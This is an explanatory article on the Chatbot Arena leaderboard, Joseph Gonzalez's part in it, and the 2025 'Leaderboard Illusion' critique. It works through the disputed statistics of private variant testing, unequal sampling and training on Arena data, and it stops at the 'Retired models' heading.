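# Joseph Gonzalez and the "Leaderboard Illusion" Critique of Chatbot Arena

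## Chatbot Arena, Gonzalez's part in it, and the 2025 critique

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by visitors' votes. It opened in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Joseph Gonzalez, a professor of computer science there, co-authored the papers that introduced it. AI companies soon began citing their rankings on its leaderboard. By April 2025, its scores were influencing investment decisions worth billions of dollars, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

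That same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking had become unreliable. They said the site's operators let a few large companies test many models privately, publish only the best results and collect most of the data. The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, defended their policy and promised some changes. Their organisation, LMArena, grew out of the Berkeley project, became a company the month the paper appeared, and is now called Arena.

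### From a vote to a rating

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. They cost little and anyone can repeat them. But in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the site's design, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out that such questions bear little resemblance to real use and that many tasks have no single right answer. They also warned of contamination, in which test questions leak into training data and a model can then score well because it has already seen them. They instead let users ask their own questions and judge the answers.

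In each comparison on the site, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it. The operators also filter out conversations that name a model or its maker. In this mode, the site draws the two models instead of letting the visitor pick them, and how often it draws each one later became a point of dispute.

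By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with roughly 8,000 votes per model. About 77 percent of the conversations were in English. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rest on a single question and its two answers. Later that year, when Chiang and colleagues presented their paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, they counted more than 1.5 million votes.

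Counting wins would be a poor way to rank the models, since one may have met weaker opponents than another. LMArena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor i a strength βi and derives from two strengths the chance that one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

If the two strengths are equal, the chance is one half, and it approaches 1 as i's lead grows. A computer searches for the set of strengths that would have made the actual votes most probable. Each vote carries less weight the more often the site draws that pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the result. An earlier version of the site used Elo ratings, familiar from chess, but Chiang and colleagues switched because Bradley-Terry strengths are better suited to statistical estimation.

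For the public leaderboard LMArena rescales each strength so that it looks like a chess rating:

Arena Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

The factor 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. The 1000 sets the starting point of the scale and doesn't affect the probability of a win, which depends only on the difference between two strengths.

Suppose one model leads another by 50 points. Dividing 50 by 173.7 gives a difference in strength of 0.288, and the formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.288)), or about 0.57. Leaving ties aside, the higher-rated model should win about 57 battles in 100. A 100-point lead means about 64 wins in 100, and a 10-point lead means just over 51. The rating also accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. A model that wins 60 percent of its battles against opponents rated 1200 is rated about 1270, while a model with the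 same record against opponents rated 1300 is rated about 1370.

LMArena publishes a confidence interval with each score because the score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If the voting were repeated many times, 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals calculated from it would contain the model's true score. The interval's width depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents of known strength, the margin is roughly 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 11 after 4,000. The order of two models 10 points apart may therefore be due to chance.

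In the 2024 paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. If three models score 1300, 1292 and 1285, each with a margin of 11 points, all three share first place. This rule protects models from being ranked too low. Chiang and colleagues noted that a guarantee against ranking them too high would need the opposite comparison. The intervals account for chance in the score of a model entered once and kept, but not for the selection that occurs when a provider (a company or laboratory that submits models) enters several versions and publishes the highest-scoring one, the practice at the centre of the 2025 critique.

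### Gonzalez's role

Gonzalez is one of the senior academics behind the project. According to AI Council's biography, *Joseph Gonzalez*, he leads LM-Sys, the research group that Chatbot Arena came from, and co-directs Berkeley's RISE and Sky Computing laboratories. He is listed tenth of eleven authors on the 2024 paper, just before Ion Stoica, and computer scientists usually list senior advisers near the end.

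Gonzalez had already co-written *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the first research paper to present the site. He, Lianmin Zheng and their co-authors tested whether a strong language model could stand in for human voters. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human verdicts more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. AI judging matters to the later dispute because the critics used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site with answers graded by an AI judge, to measure the value of Chatbot Arena's data.

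Another of his 2023 papers is closer to the critique's concerns. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Shuo Yang, Gonzalez and colleagues showed that reworded or translated test questions get past the usual checks for leaked material, which look for matching text. A fairly small model they trained on such rewordings scored about as well as GPT-4. The 2024 paper cites this work as a reason to prefer live questions to fixed ones. Singh and colleagues later argued that Chatbot Arena's prompts are repetitive enough to allow a similar problem.

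No documented evidence connects Gonzalez with running the company. Felicis' *Arena*, an investor's profile, names Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica as the three founders, as does The Next Web (2026). The business role listed in Gonzalez's biography is at another company, RunLLM, where he is a co-founder and Head of AI.

No public statement by Gonzalez about *The Leaderboard Illusion* has turned up. He discussed Chatbot Arena as a community benchmark in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *Evaluating LLMs with Chatbot Arena and Joseph E. Gonzalez*, but it dates from December 17, 2024, four months before the paper. LMArena's written reply on Arena's website names no author, and his colleague Stoica responded in the press. There is therefore no basis for attributing the organisation's defence to Gonzalez personally.

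### The paper and its evidence

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has thirteen authors. Eight of them, including the first author, Shivalika Singh, and the senior author, Sara Hooker, worked at Cohere, which builds language models, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. Four others came from Princeton, Stanford, the University of Waterloo and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The remaining author, Noah Smith, was at both the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory with its own models on Chatbot Arena.

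*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in April 2025. The authors revised it in May, after LMArena had raised objections with them and said the two sides were working together to amend some of the claims. They presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, at the end of the year. The May abstract named Meta as the company that had tested 27 private variants (unreleased versions under code names), while the abstract in the conference listing refers only to "one provider".

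The study covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025 and draws on about 2 million battles. LMArena had published nearly all of these battles, 1.9 million in analysis notebooks and 100,000 in a dataset. It had also shared about 43,000 battles with Cohere. The study also uses about 14,000 entries from the leaderboard's history and 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received through the site.

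The size of the collection adds little support to the most contentious finding, because LMArena removes battles with private variants from the data it releases. Singh and colleagues instead looked for these variants by running battles on the site automatically between January and March 2025. They collected 5,800 battles, which they also used to calculate how often the site showed each provider's models. The findings on private testing and exposure therefore describe about three months, which happened to include Meta's preparations for releasing its Llama 4 models.

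The paper makes four claims. First, a few providers, Meta above all, could test many private variants at once and publish only the best score, which inflated their ratings. Second, providers of proprietary models received far more of the site's prompts and votes than providers whose models anyone can download. Third, training on this data makes a model markedly better at the kind of prompt Chatbot Arena attracts, with little or no gain elsewhere. Fourth, LMArena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. This can make the remaining ratings unreliable, because the Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons that link all the models under similar conditions.

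Singh and colleagues thought the problems had probably built up over time, through design choices and concessions to large providers, as the academic project became far more important than anyone had planned. They did not accuse the operators of setting out to rig the ranking, but they were harsher about the providers, whose part in gaming the scores they called "a new low for the AI research field". They sent LMArena their recommendations before publishing.

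### What each side stood to gain

Cohere competes on the leaderboard it criticised. It submitted two models in March 2024, Aya Expanse in October 2024, and two more in March 2025. The study grew out of a complaint by Aya Expanse's developers, who noticed that their model seemed to appear much less often than proprietary models and in November 2024 asked the organisers why. During those discussions they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants.

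The next month, LMArena published a policy statement that included a commitment to sample models consistently. The authors believe their questions partly prompted it. They continued to see unequal exposure and unfamiliar code names, and decided to collect data systematically. As part of this work, Cohere submitted its own private variants for the first time and did not tell LMArena that two of them were identical copies. "The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses both the company's submissions and these experiments.

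A fairer share of battles and a limit on private testing would help Cohere against larger rivals. Because of this interest, the paper's findings call for the most caution where they rest on judgements that outsiders cannot easily repeat, such as which company was behind a code name. The authors made these attributions by asking each model who made it, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong. Their counts from LMArena's public records are easier to trust, since anyone can redo them.

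LMArena was incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web, and raised $100 million in its first funding round that May, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). A finding that the leaderboard was unreliable therefore came at a bad time for the company's founders. In January 2026 the company announced that it had raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). One of the two lead investors was UC Investments, which manages the assets of the University of California, Gonzalez's employer. The university therefore has a financial interest in the company, though this is not evidence that Gonzalez has one himself.

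The company's money comes largely from the kind of organisation that its leaderboard ranks. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reports that the company sells evaluation services to AI laboratories and other businesses, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to refine their models. It does not state whether those three pay. The company launched its first commercial product in September 2025, and sales were running at more than $30 million a year by December and $100 million a year by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported in October that the latest round valued the company at $3.1 billion and brought its total funding to $450 million.

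LMArena did not sell evaluations during the months that Singh and colleagues studied, so evaluation fees cannot explain the unequal treatment they reported. The conflict of interest has grown since then. LMArena now earns its income from AI laboratories while deciding how many variants they may test, how often their models appear and when a model leaves the site. The value of what it sells depends on the public's belief that those decisions are fair.

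## Private testing and publishing only the best score

A provider can test several private variants on Chatbot Arena and see how each one scores before deciding which to release. Singh and colleagues call releasing only the highest scorer a best-of-N strategy, where N is the number of variants tested, and say it inflates ratings. LMArena replies that luck has little effect on scores and that helping a company find its best variant is a proper use of the site.

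### How many variants each provider tested

To count private variants, Singh and colleagues ran 5,864 automated battles from January to March 2025, about 150 a day. Their script asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes telling them to give only their name and who trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking. In March they also ran about 500 battles on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models, which interpret images.

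"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Across the two leaderboards, Cohere had six and OpenAI three. Nvidia had two, and xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one each. The paper found none from an academic laboratory.

These attributions depend on models naming their makers correctly, which they don't always do. Models under six code names identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model but belonged to an LMArena research project. One Amazon variant named its maker only three times and withheld the name in most of its replies. The amount of evidence also varies. A Meta variant called "kronus" identified itself 73 times, while seven variants called "unicorn-engine" did so 18 times in total. Models under another 14 code names never gave a usable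 answer, and "The Leaderboard Illusion" leaves them unattributed.

Hemmadi (2025) corrected his article, *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, after Cohere Labs said it had revised its numbers for Google's pre-release testing. In the May version of the paper, most of Google's ten variants are Gemini models and one is Gemma 3, an open-weight model.

The totals could be too low, because a sample of 150 battles a day can miss a variant that the site rarely shows. They could also be too high, because two code names may refer to the same model, as two of Cohere's did. The three months fell just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's count of 27 may be well above the company's usual number.

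Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older than their sample. They point to November 2024, when a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They doubt that a company could lead twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. Their inference is plausible, but Google may simply have had two releases ready.

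A larger gap in the evidence is that the authors never saw the scores of other companies' private variants. Their counts show how many chances a provider had to pick a high scorer, but not whether it did.

### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a provider enters 50 identical copies of a model. Each copy gets different opponents, prompts and voters, so the 50 scores vary around the same true strength. If the provider keeps only the highest score, it has chosen a copy whose votes happened to go well, and the part of the score that comes from this luck is the selection bias. Singh and colleagues prove that if such scores vary at all, the highest of two or more is higher on average than the score of a single entry.

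The size of the bias depends on how noisy each score is. A vote between two equally strong models resembles the toss of a fair coin, and n such votes fix a Bradley-Terry strength with a standard error of 2/√n. Converting this to Arena Score points means multiplying by 400 / ln 10:

σ = (400 / ln 10) × 2/√n ≈ 347.4 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the noise is 347.4 / √3000, or about 6.3 points. For N identical variants, Singh and colleagues then estimate the selection bias as:

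bias ≈ σ × √(2 ln N)

With 50 variants this gives 17.7 points. The formula is an approximation that is accurate only when N is very large, and at 50 it is too high. The exact expected maximum of 50 draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points here. LMArena simulated the same case and reported about 11 points in the reply on its website. For 27 variants, the number attributed to Meta, the exact figure is just under 13 points.

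The two sides are therefore close on the effect of luck alone. A 14-point bias would make a model that wins 50 battles in 100 look like one that wins 52. It could still change the order at the top of the leaderboard, where a few points may separate several models.

LMArena adds, correctly, that the bias fades as the site collects more votes, because selection doesn't bias votes cast after the provider has made its choice. If selection has inflated a model's score by 14 points at 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will halve the bias to about 7 points, assuming the old votes still count. At 30,000 total votes, it will be about 1.4 points.

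But companies advertise their rankings at launch. At the time of the critique, LMArena announced a pre-tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With so few votes, the noise is 7.8 points, and the best score among 50 identical variants would be about 17 points too high at launch.

### Real differences between variants

Near the end of development, providers usually have several candidate models trained on somewhat different data or with different settings. They seldom test 50 identical copies. Because some candidates are better than others, choosing the highest scorer selects for real strength as well as luck.

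Singh and colleagues illustrate this with variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points. Voting noise raises the total standard deviation to √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, so the best of 50 variants should score about 2.25 × 21 = 47 points above the average. True differences account for 91 percent of the total variance, so about 43 of those points are real and about 4 are luck. The paper gives 56 points because it uses the approximate formula, which would give about 59 if it included the voting noise.

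The 20-point spread is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the exact calculation gives:

| Spread in true strength | Highest score, compared with the average variant | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | +18 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 points | +47 | 43 | 4 |

New votes remove only the part of the best score's advantage that came from luck. If a provider's variants differ by 20 points, the published variant keeps an advantage of about 43 points however long voting continues, enough to win 56 of every 100 battles against the provider's average variant.

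LMArena sees nothing wrong with this. It wrote in its reply that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help people find the best one. In a statement quoted by Hemmadi, it said that pre-release testing shows providers which variant the community prefers and doesn't bias the leaderboard.

The critics object that private testing distorts comparisons between providers. A rival that submits only one model must choose it from its own candidates using other tests, which may favour a different model from the one that would score best on the Arena. In one of the paper's simulations, a provider whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger competitor because it can test several and publish the best, while the competitor submits only one. The leaderboard then makes the weaker family of models look stronger.

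The 43 "real" points reflect what this site's voters prefer, which may differ from general quality. Willison observed that these voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A provider with many variants can find the one whose style suits the voters, even if it is no more accurate or useful than the rest. LMArena's defence works if the leaderboard is meant to rank released models by popularity, but it is weaker if readers use the ranking to judge which company has the best technology.

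Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first public response. LMArena had said its policy stopped providers from reporting their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model they released. That policy prevents a provider from advertising the score of a model it never releases, but the provider can still release whichever variant scored highest and withdraw the others, which was the practice the critics had described. Willison wanted each leading model to carry a footnote giving the number of variants its provider had tried and all their scores, so that readers could see whether the whole family was strong or one variant had stood out.

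### The disputed 100-point gain

Much of the early argument concerned a larger claimed gain of about 100 points. According to The Decoder, the researchers found that ten entries could raise a model's score by that much even when the versions barely differed. LMArena responded in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, where it attributed the same gain to 20 variants.

In its note, LMArena mainly objects that the simulation behind the number had little to do with Chatbot Arena. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and recorded the highest, without simulating any battles or fitting a Bradley-Terry model, so the size of the gain came from the variance the researchers had picked. When LMArena simulated identical submissions using real data from the site, it found an effect about ten times smaller. It said the critics had confused luck with the legitimate choice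 of a better model.

The objection to the 100-point figure is sound. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above the average, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, or about 54 with 20 variants. Variants that "barely differ" cannot have scores that far apart after a few thousand votes.

But LMArena simulated identical models, so its 11-point figure measures only luck and leaves out whatever a provider gains by finding a stronger variant. The Decoder reports that LMArena called the study's simulations unrealistic for treating all variants as equally strong, since versions of a model often differ. If they do differ, the total advantage is larger than 11 points.

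Singh and colleagues replaced the simulation in their May revision. The new one generates battles, estimates scores with a Bradley-Terry model and shows a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. This is half the headline figure of 100 points from ten variants, which still appears in the summary at the start of the same section. The revised figure depends on an assumed spread, because a gain that large requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and voting noise can account for only a small part of that.

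### The Aya Vision experiment

The authors also tested the effect on the live site in March 2025 with Aya Vision, Cohere's family of models for text and images. They submitted two identical copies of the smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069, with a margin of error of roughly 19 to 23 points, and the other 1052, with a margin of 21 to 22. Four other models ranked between them.

They then compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1097, with a margin of error of 25 to 29 points, and the other scored 1059, with a margin of 18 to 23. Nine models ranked between them.

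LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between their scores is statistical noise. It also complained that the critics had left out the intervals it had sent them. The May revision includes those intervals.

The gap does look like noise. If the published margins are 95 percent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average and by 17 or more roughly a quarter of the time. But a best-of-N strategy exploits noise, so LMArena's explanation doesn't refute the critics' point that a provider could keep whichever copy happened to score higher. The experiment cannot measure the usual benefit of doing this. The better of two such copies would score only about 6 points too high on average. Margins this wide correspond to only about 1,000 votes per copy, and the benefit would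 shrink with more votes.

The gap between the 32B versions is harder to attribute to chance. Their intervals also overlap, but two equally strong models with those margins of error would score 38 or more points apart only about 3% of the time. Taken at face value, the result suggests a spread in true strength of around 24 points, close to the 20 assumed in the paper's example. But one pair of models is very weak evidence for this estimate, and another company's variants might be much more alike.

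In their slides for the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented the experiment with identical copies as proof that withdrawing scores lets providers raise their ratings.

### Independent estimates

Two statistical papers from 2026 examine the problem on other leaderboards. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) use Meta's 27 variants as their reference case. They point out that models adapted from the same base tend to make the same mistakes. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, and each extra variant adds less chance of a lucky score than an independent model would. In their examples, a lead obtained by choosing the best of 27 related variants must meet the same statistical threshold as one obtained by choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

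This discount probably matters less on Chatbot Arena. Yang and Chen audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, where every model answers the same fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, different users judge different variants on different prompts, so the noise in the variants' scores should be closer to independent.

Yang and Chen's audit found that in 391 of 394 cases where one model ranked directly above another, the lead lacked statistical support even before they allowed for hidden variants. Among the few leads that had support, one claim to third place lost it once they assumed three hidden variants, while a wider lead on a newer version of the leaderboard kept it under every adjustment they displayed. Because public data don't show how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen calculate how many a published lead could withstand. This workaround would be unnecessary if leaderboards disclosed the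 number, as Willison had asked.

Even without private testing, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because ranking first depends partly on luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this effect inflated first-place scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two joint leaders. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than this. Private selection adds to the inflation because it gives one company several chances to get a lucky score.

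### Was private testing disclosed and open to all?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured selected providers. LMArena responds that the rules had been public since March 1, 2024, and applied to everyone.

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, published its testing policy. A version updated in May 2024 allowed providers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMSYS would keep such a model on the site until its rating settled or the provider withdrew it, then privately share the score and up to 20 percent of the votes with the provider. Anyone who read the policy could have known that providers were testing models in private and that some results would never be published.

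LMArena disclosed private testing from the start, but its policy did not at first mention testing several variants of one model at the same time, which makes a best-of-N strategy possible. In its reply to the critics, LMArena promised to add this. By mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed all providers to test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints. The version updated on April 30, 2026 still permitted anonymous testing of unreleased models (Arena, 2026).

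The charge of favouritism is harder to prove. LMArena says that large laboratories test more variants because they build more models. To show that others had access, it says it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere between January 2025 and its reply, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted six for Cohere through March, so either their script missed some or Cohere submitted more in April. Their list also includes small companies such as Reka and StepFun.

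Cohere's nine tests show that a provider could get access once it knew to ask. But Cohere learned of parallel testing only by questioning the organisers in November 2024, so LMArena may not have told every provider about the option. The critics infer from the absence of academic laboratories among the private testers that LMArena informed only some providers, though university groups may have had no unreleased variants to test. LMArena said publicly that it tried to meet all requests "within our capacity", which left it to decide whose models to test when capacity ran short. The counts show that providers used private testing very unequally, but not that LMArena turned anyone away.

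## Unequal exposure, unequal data and retired models

Each private variant also gives its provider data, because the model must receive users' prompts to answer them. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9 percent when it ran one variant to 19.4 percent when it ran three. They argue that a few companies collect far more of this data than everyone else, partly because the site shows their models more often and retires fewer of them.

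### Who receives the data

A provider that runs its own model connects it to Chatbot Arena through an API and sees every prompt the site sends to that model. It doesn't see the votes, because users cast them on LMArena's website. A provider whose model runs on another company's servers sees neither the prompts nor the votes, but it can use the data LMArena releases to the public or ask for 20 percent of the battles involving its models, including the votes.

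Access to prompts therefore depends on who runs the model, which its licence does not determine. Cohere's Aya Expanse is open-weight, but Cohere ran the model itself and so collected the prompts sent to it.

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share by counting the battles its models played between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI had 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8 percent, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as Stanford and Allen AI. Proprietary models had 61.4 percent, 83 open-weight models had 29.7 percent and 41 open-source models had 8.8 percent. The average proprietary model played about 1.4 times as many battles as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as many as the average open-source model.

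These percentages are shares of appearances, and two models appear in each battle. With 20.4 percent of appearances, OpenAI would see about 37 percent of all prompts if the site paired models at random, so the figure understates its reach. The shares may overstate how much data open-source laboratories get, because a laboratory may receive only a fifth of the battles its models appear in.

In a reply on its website, LMArena objected to the 8.8 percent figure. It put "open models" at 40.9 percent and said the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. But the critics had counted those models separately. Their two open groups total 38.5 percent, close to LMArena's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

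LMArena's unit of measurement is also unclear. Its anniversary post, *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025), refers to "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model". Taken literally, this would give open models between 20 and 41 percent of the places in battles, depending on how often they met each other. Either way, the figure does not contradict the critics' estimate, and it does not measure the shares of OpenAI and Google.

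### How often the site showed each model

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. If the site had 50 models and drew them equally, each would appear in 4 percent of battles. For each provider, Singh and colleagues reported the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day in their automated sample. Google and OpenAI both reached 34 percent, xAI 22 percent and Meta 18 percent, while Allen AI and Reka stayed at about 3 percent.

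These rates are based on 100 to 200 collected battles a day. Google's maximum comes from 52 of 152 battles, which puts the true rate that day between about 27 and 42 percent. Reka's comes from 5 of 151, which is compatible with a rate from 1 to 8 percent. The gap is too wide to be chance, but the samples are too small to support a figure as precise as the critics' "ten times more".

Using the maximum also gives higher figures to providers with many models, for the same reason that a best-of-N strategy works. Suppose every model had a true rate of 5 percent and the critics collected 150 battles on each of 40 days. The highest daily rate would be about 9 percent for a provider with one model and about 11 percent for a provider with 25. Chance inflates the published maxima somewhat, but it cannot explain a rate of 34 percent.

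The individual rates suggest that novelty explains much of the rest. OpenAI's highest rate was for GPT-4.5 on the day after its release. Google's was for a private variant called "enigma", and none of its public models rose above 11 percent. Anthropic's new Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 16 percent, while its older Claude 3 Opus peaked below 2 percent. Similarly, one of Cohere's private variants reached 11 percent, but the two Aya Expanse models that had prompted its complaint peaked at about 4 percent.

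Being new did not help every model equally, though. Reka's 3 percent also came from a private variant, and an Allen AI model dated March 2025 had only 3 percent that month. Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model released the same month, had almost 11 percent. These cases give reason to suspect unequal treatment, but each rate is based on too few battles to establish it.

LMArena said in its reply to the critics that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience. In the anniversary post, it said it also shows new models more often because they need votes quickly before their scores can settle.

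Only the second reason serves measurement. In the 2024 paper that Gonzalez co-authored, Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing pairs in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about them. For a pair with n votes and variance Σ in its estimated win rate, the rule is:

chance of drawing the pair ∝ √(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n+1))

If two pairs of models had equal variances, this rule would make the site draw a pair with 100 votes about eight times as often as a pair with 400. As a popular model's score settled, the site would gradually show it less often and show others more. Singh and colleagues found no sign that LMArena used the rule, and they recommended that it do so.

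### What reweighting corrects

LMArena's main defence is statistical. In the current policy on its website, it states that scores remain unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets, because the calculation reweights the votes. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair of models. By January 2024, Arena had matched GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, and Gemini Pro against the 13B version of Llama 2 in 30. If those counts reflect the drawing probabilities, a vote on the second pair weighs about 100 times as much as a vote on the first.

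The method aims to estimate the score each model would have if every pair of models were equally likely to be compared, which addresses the worry that a model could gain points simply by appearing often. Extra battles do make a score more precise, so the scores of rarely shown models will vary more.

The correction does not address unequal access to data, because LMArena applies it when calculating scores, after the prompts have reached the providers. A prompt whose vote counts for very little in the ranking is still as useful for training as any other.

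### Does Arena data help a model on the Arena?

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The versions differed only in their training data, of which 0, 30 or 70 percent came from Arena and the rest from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers trained each version for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step and didn't tune the settings to improve the results.

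The researchers then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
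| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112 percent is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which brought the model about level with its opponent. Most of the improvement came with the first 30 percent of Arena data. With 500 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 2 points, so that initial increase is far beyond what chance would produce, and the smaller one that followed probably is too.

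Singh and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gain is specific to the Arena. MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right answer from four options, and a model might get much better at conversation without improving at this. A second test of open-ended answers, using prompts from outside Chatbot Arena, would have shown whether the gain carried over. Battle data contains other models' answers as well as prompts, so part of the improvement may have come from imitating strong answers.

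LMArena objected on different grounds, pointing out that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the result did not support a claim about Chatbot Arena itself. The critics answer that Arena-Hard's rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on prompts like those in the test, because such training could raise the model's score with the AI judge more than with human voters.

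Singh and colleagues revised the paper in response to the objection. In the May 2025 abstract, they claimed gains of up to 112 percent "on the arena distribution". In the conference version, they changed this to "on ArenaHard, a test set from the arena distribution", which describes what they measured. Nobody has shown how many points the same training would add to a score on the live site.

The critics also did not document any company training on its Arena prompts. They consider such training likely, and note that a company could also use the prompts to generate artificial examples or to decide which kinds of training data to favour. Some such use is more than likely, because LMArena's policy is to share conversations from pre-release tests with providers expressly to help them improve their models.

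How much this disadvantages smaller laboratories depends on what data they can get elsewhere. By its second anniversary, LMArena had published 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 votes. LMArena (2025) later released another 140,000 conversations from that spring and summer. The Cohere experiment used at most about 116,000 Arena examples, so a laboratory with no privileged access could attempt something similar. The large providers' advantage is having more data and newer data. Singh and colleagues think some may have five to ten times as much as the experiment used, and a company with its own API does not have to wait for LMArena to publish data.

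### Repeated prompts

Fresh data is most valuable if next month's questions resemble this month's. Singh and colleagues looked for repeated prompts in the single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month eliminated 20 percent of the prompts on average and 26.5 percent in March. The overlap between months was smaller, with 7.3 percent of December's prompts reappearing word for word in January, or 9 percent counting close rewordings.

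LMArena had published a similar finding but presented it more positively. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75 percent of each day's prompts were unlike any from previous days. It used a looser definition of a duplicate than the critics did and a different program to measure similarity, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

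Many of the repeated prompts give a provider no advantage. Some users ask several pairs of models the same question in a row, and removing those repeats raised the share of unique prompts from 65 to 80 percent. Another 2.1 percent of prompts were greetings such as "hi", which LMArena discounts when it calculates the rankings. Providers could more easily exploit favourite test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which users ask much more often whenever a prominent model comes out.

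The overlap between months puts a rough upper limit on how much a model could gain from memorising prompts. Suppose 7.3 percent of a month's battles used prompts from the month before, and a model that otherwise won half its battles won all of these. Its overall win rate would be 53.7 percent, worth about 25 Arena Score points. Real gains would be smaller, because no model wins every vote even on a familiar question. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) had earlier found that about 9 percent of prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and that removing them hardly changed its win rate.

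Knowing what kinds of questions users ask could matter more than knowing the exact questions. Singh and colleagues describe a user base that leans towards developers and likes puzzles and mathematics. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A provider can tailor a model to these tastes without memorising any prompts.

### Retired models

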